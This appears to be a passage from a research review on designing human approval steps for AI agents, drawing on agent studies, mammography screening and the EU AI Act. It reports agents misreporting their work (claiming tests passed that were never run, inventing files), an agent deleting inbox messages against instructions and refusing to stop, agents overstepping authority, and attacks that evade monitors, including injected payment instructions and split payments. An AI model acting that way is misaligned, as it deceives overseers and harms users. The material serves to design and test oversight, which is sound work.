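Users can also decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Yan compared three arrangements with 113 people without a software background. Earlier sections covered the 34 who approved every action and the 44 who decided only on actions a model had not allowed. The other 35 wrote standing rules before the agent started.

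In one condition, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. The agent then went through the same simulated day as in the other conditions, which included seven actions beyond the assigned task.

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people asked to approve each action (margin of error 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who had the model's help, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

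Most rules didn't settle anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten.

| What the rule did with an overreach action | Actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the user | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allowed it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Blocked it automatically | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| All | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action.

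The rules filtered the prompts, which could explain part of this gap but not all of it. Someone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But if people with rules had been as willing to approve overreach as those who judged every action, they would have approved about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had reached them as prompts, that would be only half of the 199.

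The rarity of overreach doesn't explain the weaker protection either, since about half of the prompts that people with rules saw were for overreach, compared with 39% for those who approved every action. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already been careful, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. The protection was also weaker among the first 94 participants, before Yan recruited more people for the rules condition alone.

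"Ask" was a reasonable rule for spending, sending and deleting, because the task required some of these actions and not others. A blanket rule would have allowed too much or blocked necessary work. The task didn't require the agent to read any private information, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of that overreach without blocking necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", but participants couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that the task wouldn't require private information.

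The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. Participants with rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything. This difference could be due to chance. Over weeks of use, the saving would probably grow, because people write the rules only once. Participants felt equally in control in all three conditions, although those with rules had let more overreach through.

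A working version would also need software to recognise which rule applies. Yan tested a model that sorts an agent's tools into categories. With a simulated "never" rule, it missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. The experiment with people avoided this problem by assigning every action to its category beforehand.

### More confidence without more errors found

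A fuller display can make people feel sure without helping them notice mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses the web and shows a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

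In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. On another task, the participant believed a trace that recorded three items in a shopping basket when there were only two.

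The second study compared three kinds of summary of work the agent had already finished. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Different summaries came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A list of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

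In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the original. Each participant judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
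| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't help people find more errors, but those who found one took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer. With the original display, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The table is based on only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and the margin of error for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

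In the four-screen study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy better as the screens showed more. The source of the information may explain the difference. The consequences on the fourth screen were always true, whereas the checklist followed the agent's account, so it showed a green tick even if the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement.

An agent's report is often a poor guide to what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the agent's final report mentioned about one action in 11. A summary has to leave things out, but some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

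When an agent had followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report matched what it had done. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead. A user who approves a plan and later reads a report that matches it may therefore not realise that the agent did something else.

People can also have the evidence and still miss the error. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the hidden fault. Others saw signs of the fault but misinterpreted them.

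A different display can help, however. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked an agent's finished work more successfully when they saw it as a workflow rather than a chat log. In one task, the agent had read the reviews already in a spreadsheet but failed to use them to filter out old reviews before adding more. In this small sample, only two of six people found the error in the workflow, and none found it in the chat log.

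### Detailed traces made some models too suspicious

A model that checks another model's work may have the opposite reaction to a detailed trace and reject too much. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models as overseers on 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The overseer saw customer reviews, which always included the evidence against a wrong choice.

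The researchers varied only the trace that came with the recommendation, from none at all to a long account of how the first model had supposedly checked every requirement. Overseers rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations whatever the trace. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, overseers also rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one.

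The models varied widely around this average. One model's false alarms rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate trace, while those of two Claude models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The model with the most false alarms was also almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence was not useful for spotting false alarms.

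Much of the problem came from the missing restaurant names. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's explanation was that a review's restaurant couldn't be identified. Adding the names cut false alarms sharply, but in three of the five models, false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed. These models tended to reject a recommendation unless the reviews confirmed every requirement, and a longer trace contained more claims to confirm.

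The study had no human overseers, so it doesn't show that people and models react differently to the same trace. It also doesn't show whether a persuasive trace could lead an overseer to miss an error when the evidence is harder to find. For an automated permission check, the results suggest measuring how many harmless actions the check blocks with and without the agent's explanation, because a test that counted only missed errors would have found almost no difference between these traces.

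### Why these catch rates are too high

Half of the requests in the four-screen study were harmful, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study went beyond the task. Harmful actions are far rarer in ordinary work, so because of the prevalence effect, approvers probably catch a smaller share of them there than in these studies.

The radiologists who caught 88% of cancers in a test session caught 70% in normal screening. If approvers' performance fell by the same number of standard deviations from an experiment to normal work, their catch rate would drop from 76% to about 52% when the screen stated the consequence, and from 45% to about 22% when it gave the short description. Yan's participants who reviewed every action would catch about 34% of the overreach instead of 60%. These figures are only a rough illustration of how much the difference could matter.

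The share of requests that are harmful also affects which screen looks best overall. In the four-screen study, 81% of decisions were correct with the stated consequence and 68% with the short description. If only one request in 100 were harmful and approvers behaved the same way, 86% would be correct with the stated consequence and 91% with the short description. The short description would do better because approvers refused fewer harmless actions with it, even though they approved more than twice as many harmful ones.

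The ranking of the screens for catching harm may well hold in everyday use, because approvers can't act on information a screen doesn't show. But the gap could shrink if people stop reading the extra material. The volunteers spent more than half a minute on each decision with the two fullest screens, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may not spend that long.

### No test of judging before seeing the plan

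The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that anchoring can also affect people who oversee agents. The remedy would be to have approvers write down which steps they expect, or which should be off limits, before they see an agent's plan. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

In the closest test with plans, participants were questioned too late, after they had already seen the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the system the most, without making the work feel harder. Participants thought "what if" questions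 about changing a step were more helpful, although these reduced overreliance less.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could edit a plan before an agent carried it out, but the agent wrote the first draft. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model than current ones.

In experiments with single pieces of advice, participants do judge first. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), they classified an aircraft, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), recommendations lowered people's decision threshold without improving their ability to tell cases apart, which supports the concern about seeing advice too early.

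According to research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures such as making people commit to an answer before they see the advice reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three measures meant to make people think harder failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It is therefore hard to predict whether such measures would work for a plan of ten or more steps, where the approver might not know enough to say in advance what the agent should do.

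Yan's participants came closest to deciding in advance, because they wrote their rules before seeing any of the agent's actions. But a general rule about spending money is different from a judgement about a particular task, and most of the rules postponed the decision until the agent asked.

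## How to design an approval step that catches errors

Suppose a clerk asks a company's AI agent to pay this month's 23 supplier invoices and archive the paperwork. Someone claims by email that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent plans to send €18,400 to the new account. A good approval step would stop that payment without holding up the other 22.

The design below has six parts, in the order the company would use them. Screening records support some parts, experiments with agents support others, and a few are based only on inference.

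### Choose which actions reach a person

People check poorly when they have to approve everything, so the company first decides which actions to show them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode immediately runs actions that only read or search files. It also immediately runs edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through the automated permission check.

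The company could add a fourth group of actions for a person to decide on: payments to new accounts, permanent deletions, and transfers of files outside the company. A person could also decide on actions that the automated check lacks the information to assess. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests this as an alternative to silently blocking them, provided the screen shows what information is missing.

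Agents are poor at deciding when to involve a person. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the user could restore a deleted file. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, and when a mistake would be more serious, by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

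All ten models also stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action; in one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules, they followed them with a balanced accuracy of at least 97%. Fixed rules are therefore a better basis for this part of the design than the agent's discretion. Pochampally also cites AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked first.

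All of this support comes from agent studies. Screening offers little guidance, because two readers normally examine every mammogram.

The main weakness of a fixed list is that permitted steps can add up to harm. An agent could split a large payment into ten small ones, each below the limit. The company can reduce this risk by applying its rules to running totals and to the history of each file. It can also send a few randomly chosen actions to a person, although a small sample would reveal a rare problem very slowly.

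### Write the limits before seeing the plan

Before the agent shows its plan, the clerk writes down what the agent may do and what should have changed when it finishes. The agent may pay suppliers on the current list, using the bank details on file, and spend up to €42,000, but it may not delete anything. Afterwards, the accounts should show 23 paid invoices.

Agent studies provide good evidence for stating limits, mainly because automated checks work much better with them. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to users' requests, the share of out-of-scope actions approved by the checks in three coding agents fell from 67%–92% to 8%–26%. Without stated limits, switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help.

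Stating the limits also improved the agents' actions. When each agent redid 128 tasks this way, it proposed no out-of-scope actions. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. However, the limits were complete because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key. A clerk's limits would have gaps, and the study didn't test incomplete or wrong limits.

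Writing first might also protect the clerk from anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend it for that reason in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), and note that it leaves a record for later audits. The benefit for reviewing an agent's plan is inferred from studies of other tasks, and their results are mixed. Blinding second readers raised sensitivity in the Netherlands but not in England, and answering before seeing an AI system's advice helped in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

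The best evidence against having people set rules in advance comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where people who did so blocked less overreach than people who approved each action. Most of their rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

Unlike those rules, the clerk's limits cover a single task, so the clerk knows which suppliers and amounts to expect. The form also lacks the rules' "ask" option, and anything the clerk leaves blank is forbidden or goes to someone else. This should prevent clerks from postponing the decision, but it could also block a lot of necessary work. Clerks who find that annoying may start writing "anything the task needs", which would make the limits useless.

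Software outside the agent also has to enforce the limits. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Show the record before the agent's explanation

The approval screen should start with the clerk's instruction, word for word, followed by the exact action the agent proposes and the earlier steps that led to it. For the suspicious payment, it would show the amount, the new account number and the email where the agent found that number. These facts should come from a log that the agent can't edit. The agent's explanation should appear only after the clerk has made a provisional decision.

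Agent studies support showing the facts, which more than halved harmful approvals in the four-screen experiment.

The evidence for withholding the agent's explanation is less direct. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated check because an agent could argue that an action is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. The check caught fewer overeager actions when it could read these messages and the output of the agent's tools, but Anthropic added both at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop the messages caused. When Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages, the check blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so the original instruction has to stay visible.

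The order in which human approvers should review material is inferred from radiology, where guidance recommends examining an image before reading earlier reports. Nobody appears to have tested this order in an approval step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and calls for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that experiment, the best protection is to link every statement in the summary to the log entries it is based on and to mark where evidence is missing.

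Fuller screens take more effort to read, which is another reason to send people only a few actions to approve. Volunteers rated the workload at 43 or 44 out of 100 for the two fullest screens and 27 for the short description.

The software must also run exactly what the clerk approved. If the amount or the recipient changes afterwards, it should ask again.

### Compare the plan with the limits

Software can now set the clerk's limits beside the agent's plan. In the invoice example, the comparison might look like this.

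| What the clerk wrote | What the plan and log show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay suppliers on the current list | All 23 suppliers are on the list | Within the limits |
| Use the bank details on file | €18,400 goes to an account taken from an email | Outside the limits |
| Spend up to €42,000 | The total is €41,300 | Within the limits |
| Delete nothing | The archive folder empties itself after a year | Unclear |
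| Nothing about payment dates | The agent pays one invoice three weeks early | Not covered |

In the four-screen study, the monitor worked better when it compared actions with the user's own limits. Without that comparison, it detected only 30 of 80 harmful actions that depended on earlier steps, instead of 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 of 120. General warnings about sensitive actions were therefore a poor substitute. This evidence is about software, so it is an inference that the table would help a clerk.

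A comparison also requires facts about what a command refers to. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a check that was given the limits but only the command itself approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. When the check was also given the output of the agent's earlier searches, it approved 4%. An account number doesn't show who owns the account either, so the clerk needs to see whose account it is and how the agent found it.

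Any action outside the limits should stay blocked, even if the damage looks small. In one test, Codex's check classified 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them. Its reasoning for nearly all of those 16 described the action as small, limited or reversible.

A comparison can reveal only breaches of limits the clerk thought to write. A fake invoice from a supplier already on the list would pass every row of the table, and a column of "within the limits" might reassure the clerk, much as the absence of AI marks seems to reassure radiologists. Showing what the limits don't cover helps a little. The automated permission check should also use a separate list of dangers, so that the clerk's limits are not the only protection.

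### Send disagreements to someone else

When the clerk wants to allow an action that the comparison or the automated check has rejected, a finance manager decides, under a rule that everyone knows beforehand. For a changed bank account, the rule could block the payment until the manager has phoned the supplier on the number already on file.

The main evidence for this part comes from screening. In English centres, arbitration brought recalls below the first readers' level but still caught many of the cancers that only the second readers had found. The phone call matters because it gives the manager information that neither the clerk nor the software had. The London arbitrators lacked such information for the later cancers, and they rejected the AI system's correct and incorrect flags at almost the same rate.

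The manager should also have nothing to gain from approving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating oversight from the people who benefit from the agent's work. Here, those people include the clerk who wants the invoices paid.

Arbitrators can undo good decisions. In London, they dismissed the AI system's correct flags for 93 women with cancer. A busy manager might also dismiss a correct warning about fraud. The Dutch projection suggests a partial remedy, which is to let the most serious warnings stand without arbitration. Claude Code has a similar rule, according to Anthropic. Its auto mode check never approves sending secrets or private code to outsiders, so users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The drawback is that a few legitimate actions will take longer.

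### Plant harmful test items

Without test items, the company won't know whether any of this works, because real harmful actions may be rare or go unnoticed.

Airports have the same problem with bombs and guns. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software adds pre-recorded images of weapons to the X-rays of some passengers' bags. Many countries require this. Airports usually add the images to 1% to 4% of bags, and the screener learns at once whether a threat was planted. Under EU rules, a screener who misses too many must retrain.

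The company could show the approver an invented request in the same way, such as a payment to an unknown account or a "backup" to an outside address. The software would never carry out the request, and the company would tell the approver afterwards that it was a test. The company should also include unusual but harmless requests, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

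There is good evidence that planted items can measure a catch rate. Radiologists didn't notice when Evans and colleagues added cases to their normal work, and Anthropic planted a dangerous command to measure how often its testers would catch it. CASRA (2018), an airport security newsletter, describes a study that used planted images and found that screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload. Planted requests might also make approvers better at catching real errors, but this is an inference, based partly on laboratory searches in which known targets helped.

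Many of the planted airport images look fake, which is a serious problem. Screeners found visual artefacts in 24% of the planted images that Riz à Porta and colleagues examined, and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. If approvers learn to recognise the fakes, their score will rise even though they still miss real harm. The company can base its planted items on real incidents and near misses, change them often and use each one only a few times.

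An approver's measured catch rate is also unreliable when it is based on only a few planted items. If an approver catches half of 20 items, the true rate could be 22 percentage points higher or lower. With 100 items, the margin is still about ten points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends combining data over time and using a large set of representative items. If each approver gets one planted item a day, a company would need months to judge one approver but could measure the overall rate of a team of ten within two weeks.

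### Test sets as a cheaper alternative

A separate test takes less effort than planting test items in real work. All UK mammogram readers must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that offers sets of 60 cases twice a year, usually with more difficult cancers than real screening contains (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*).

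Readers' PERFORMS scores are related to their performance in real screening. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening records. Readers with high sensitivity in real screening scored better than those with low sensitivity and low specificity.

Readers may also learn from tests. In 2021, the scheme offered an extra set of cases showing harmless features that don't need a recall. Among 317 readers who took the ordinary test before and after this set, the recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. A similar set of harmless agent actions could help approvers avoid needless refusals. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those with higher sensitivity on their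 test sets tended to improve more in real screening (a correlation of 0.69). Those with higher specificity tended to improve less (−0.53), so some of the gain may have come from flagging more women. The study was observational, so it can't show that the tests caused the improvement.

Tests are less suited to estimating how many harmful actions approvers catch on an ordinary day, because the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers in normal screening than in a test session. The company could use tests to train new approvers and planted items to monitor experienced ones.

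### Keep approvers able to judge

Even a well-designed approval step can wear out the people who use it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI agents erodes the skills and attention needed to oversee them. They add that this damage could affect the agents in turn. If tired approvers accept confident summaries, and a developer counts approvals as successes in training, the agent may learn to write more confident summaries.

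Proposed measures include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, shorter shifts and rewards for careful checking. Another proposal is to track warning signs, such as reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same. A missed test item could trigger a break or retraining.

In reply to objections, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts. They argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader, and no screen can cure exhaustion from a long session. They also say that nobody has shown better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, and that training on users' preferences can reward pleasing answers over accurate ones.

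Mitchell and colleagues make their proposals in a position paper and draw mostly on research into other kinds of work. The mammogram studies raise doubts about two of the proposals. Enforced breaks made readers less tired but didn't measurably improve their accuracy, and readers in England became much faster during long sessions with little loss of detection. A falling review time is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and planted items are a better test. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start working for the score. Using the results to decide on training and workload, but not on pay, would reduce both risks.

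Approval is only one form of oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) discusses auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. The company could audit harmful actions much as screening programmes review interval cancers, by tracing each action back to its approval and asking whether a careful person could have noticed the problem then.

### What EU law will require

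The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and education (European Commission, *Article 14*). This requirement probably wouldn't cover an agent that only manages a company's files and payments, but it probably would if the agent also ranked job applicants.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them safely. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard, since urging people to pay attention had no effect in vigilance experiments.

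*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to costly studies of whether oversight works. A checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has read about automation bias. Planted test items would show whether the overseer notices errors, and would cost less than a full study.

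For systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as faces in camera footage, the law also requires at least two competent, trained people to verify and confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Either person can therefore stop a false match, just as either reader can trigger a recall in a programme without arbitration. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Given the Dutch results, hiding it would be safer. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

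The EU postponed these rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By that update, only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had appeared, and it covers quality management.

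### Where the comparison with screening fails

An agent that calls its plan safe is judging its own work, unlike a first reader who passes a mammogram, which existed before the reader saw it. The misunderstanding that produced a bad plan will often reappear in the agent's explanation of it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents hid failures by inventing files or reporting results they couldn't support. An agent's confidence is therefore weaker evidence than a first reader's, so this design relies on a separate log and a separate check.

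Both radiologists can search the same image, but the approval screen may not show an agent's history, which holds much of the evidence about its action. Catch rates from radiology screening are therefore a poor guide to approval gates, whose results depend heavily on what the software has recorded. In the four-screen study, removing part of the record reduced the monitor's detections from 69 to 51 of the 80 harmful actions that depended on earlier steps.

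Unlike a mammogram reader, a person approving an AI agent's actions may have no training and usually wants the task done. Training could help with the lack of skill, but the only way to address the approver's interest in finishing the task is to have someone without that interest approve the actions.

Finally, unlike a tumour, harm from an agent may be deliberately hidden where reviewers tend to overlook it. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions: an agent going too far in trying to help, an honest mistake, instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and an agent pursuing its own goal. The company says it doesn't currently see the last in practice. The fake email about the supplier's bank is an example of an attack.

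Attackers can look for requests that a check tends to allow. When researchers adapted their attacks to the monitor in the four-screen study, it detected 60 of 80 harmful actions instead of 69. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, and the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the testers had designed those attacks against an older model.

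A 93% catch rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Two checks also offer less protection if an attacker finds a weakness they share. The company should therefore vary its test items and let people who don't know how the approval step was designed try to defeat it.

### Three arrangements for 1,000 actions a day

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions a day that could need approval, and ten of them are harmful. The comparison below uses figures from different experiments, so it illustrates the trade-offs and doesn't predict results. It assumes the following:

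- **Harmful actions:** they are as easy to recognise as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.
- **Prompts for everything:** people stop 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, and refuse 3% of harmless ones, the overall rejection rate in Claude Code. They spend 16 seconds on each, the median for the short description in the four-screen study.
- **Automated check:** it stops 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rate that Anthropic measured on 10,000 of its own employees' actions. It takes none of the reviewers' time.
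- **Careful reviews:** a rule picks 20 of the actions that the check has allowed, and these include half of the harmful ones it missed. A person spends three minutes on each and refuses 14% of the harmless ones.
- **Skill of the careful reviewer:** the person catches between 20% and 52% of the harmful actions among those 20. The upper figure is the earlier estimate for normal work with the best approval screen. The lower one allows for shared blind spots, because Anthropic's testers caught the check's misses only 38% as often as dangerous commands in general.

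| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, of 990 | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for everything | 1.4 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Automated check alone | 8.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Check and 20 careful reviews | 9.0 to 9.2 | 7 | 1 |

The automated check accounts for most of the harmful actions stopped. The careful reviews stop one more every four to nine days, and each one takes roughly four to nine hours of reviewing. That time would be well spent on stopping an €18,400 payment to a thief, but not on preventing an overwritten draft. If people instead answered a prompt for every action that the check had allowed, they would stop one more harmful action about every 18 days, and each would take about 80 hours of their time.

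The most important assumption is that the rule finds half of the harmful actions that the check missed, and no study supports that figure. If the company picked the 20 actions at random, the reviews would stop one more harmful action every three to seven months, so a few careful reviews are useful only if the company can tell which actions are likely to be harmful.

The table may overstate how many harmful actions both the prompts and the check would stop. If people caught about 5% of them, the rate at which testers caught them late in their sessions, they would stop one every two days. If the check missed 17%, the miss rate in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases, it would stop 8.3 of the ten.

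The check could do much worse if the harmful actions broke limits that nobody had written down. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code's check, which are based on only 24 actions, it would stop 3.3 of the ten harmful actions without written limits and 9.2 with them. If the company gave the agent ten tasks a day and clerks spent two minutes writing down the limits for each, this would take 20 minutes a day and could prevent far more harm than the hour of careful reviews.

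Planting one test item a day among the careful reviews would take another three minutes. It would also raise the share of reviewed requests that look harmful from about 3% to 7%, which might counteract some of the prevalence effect.
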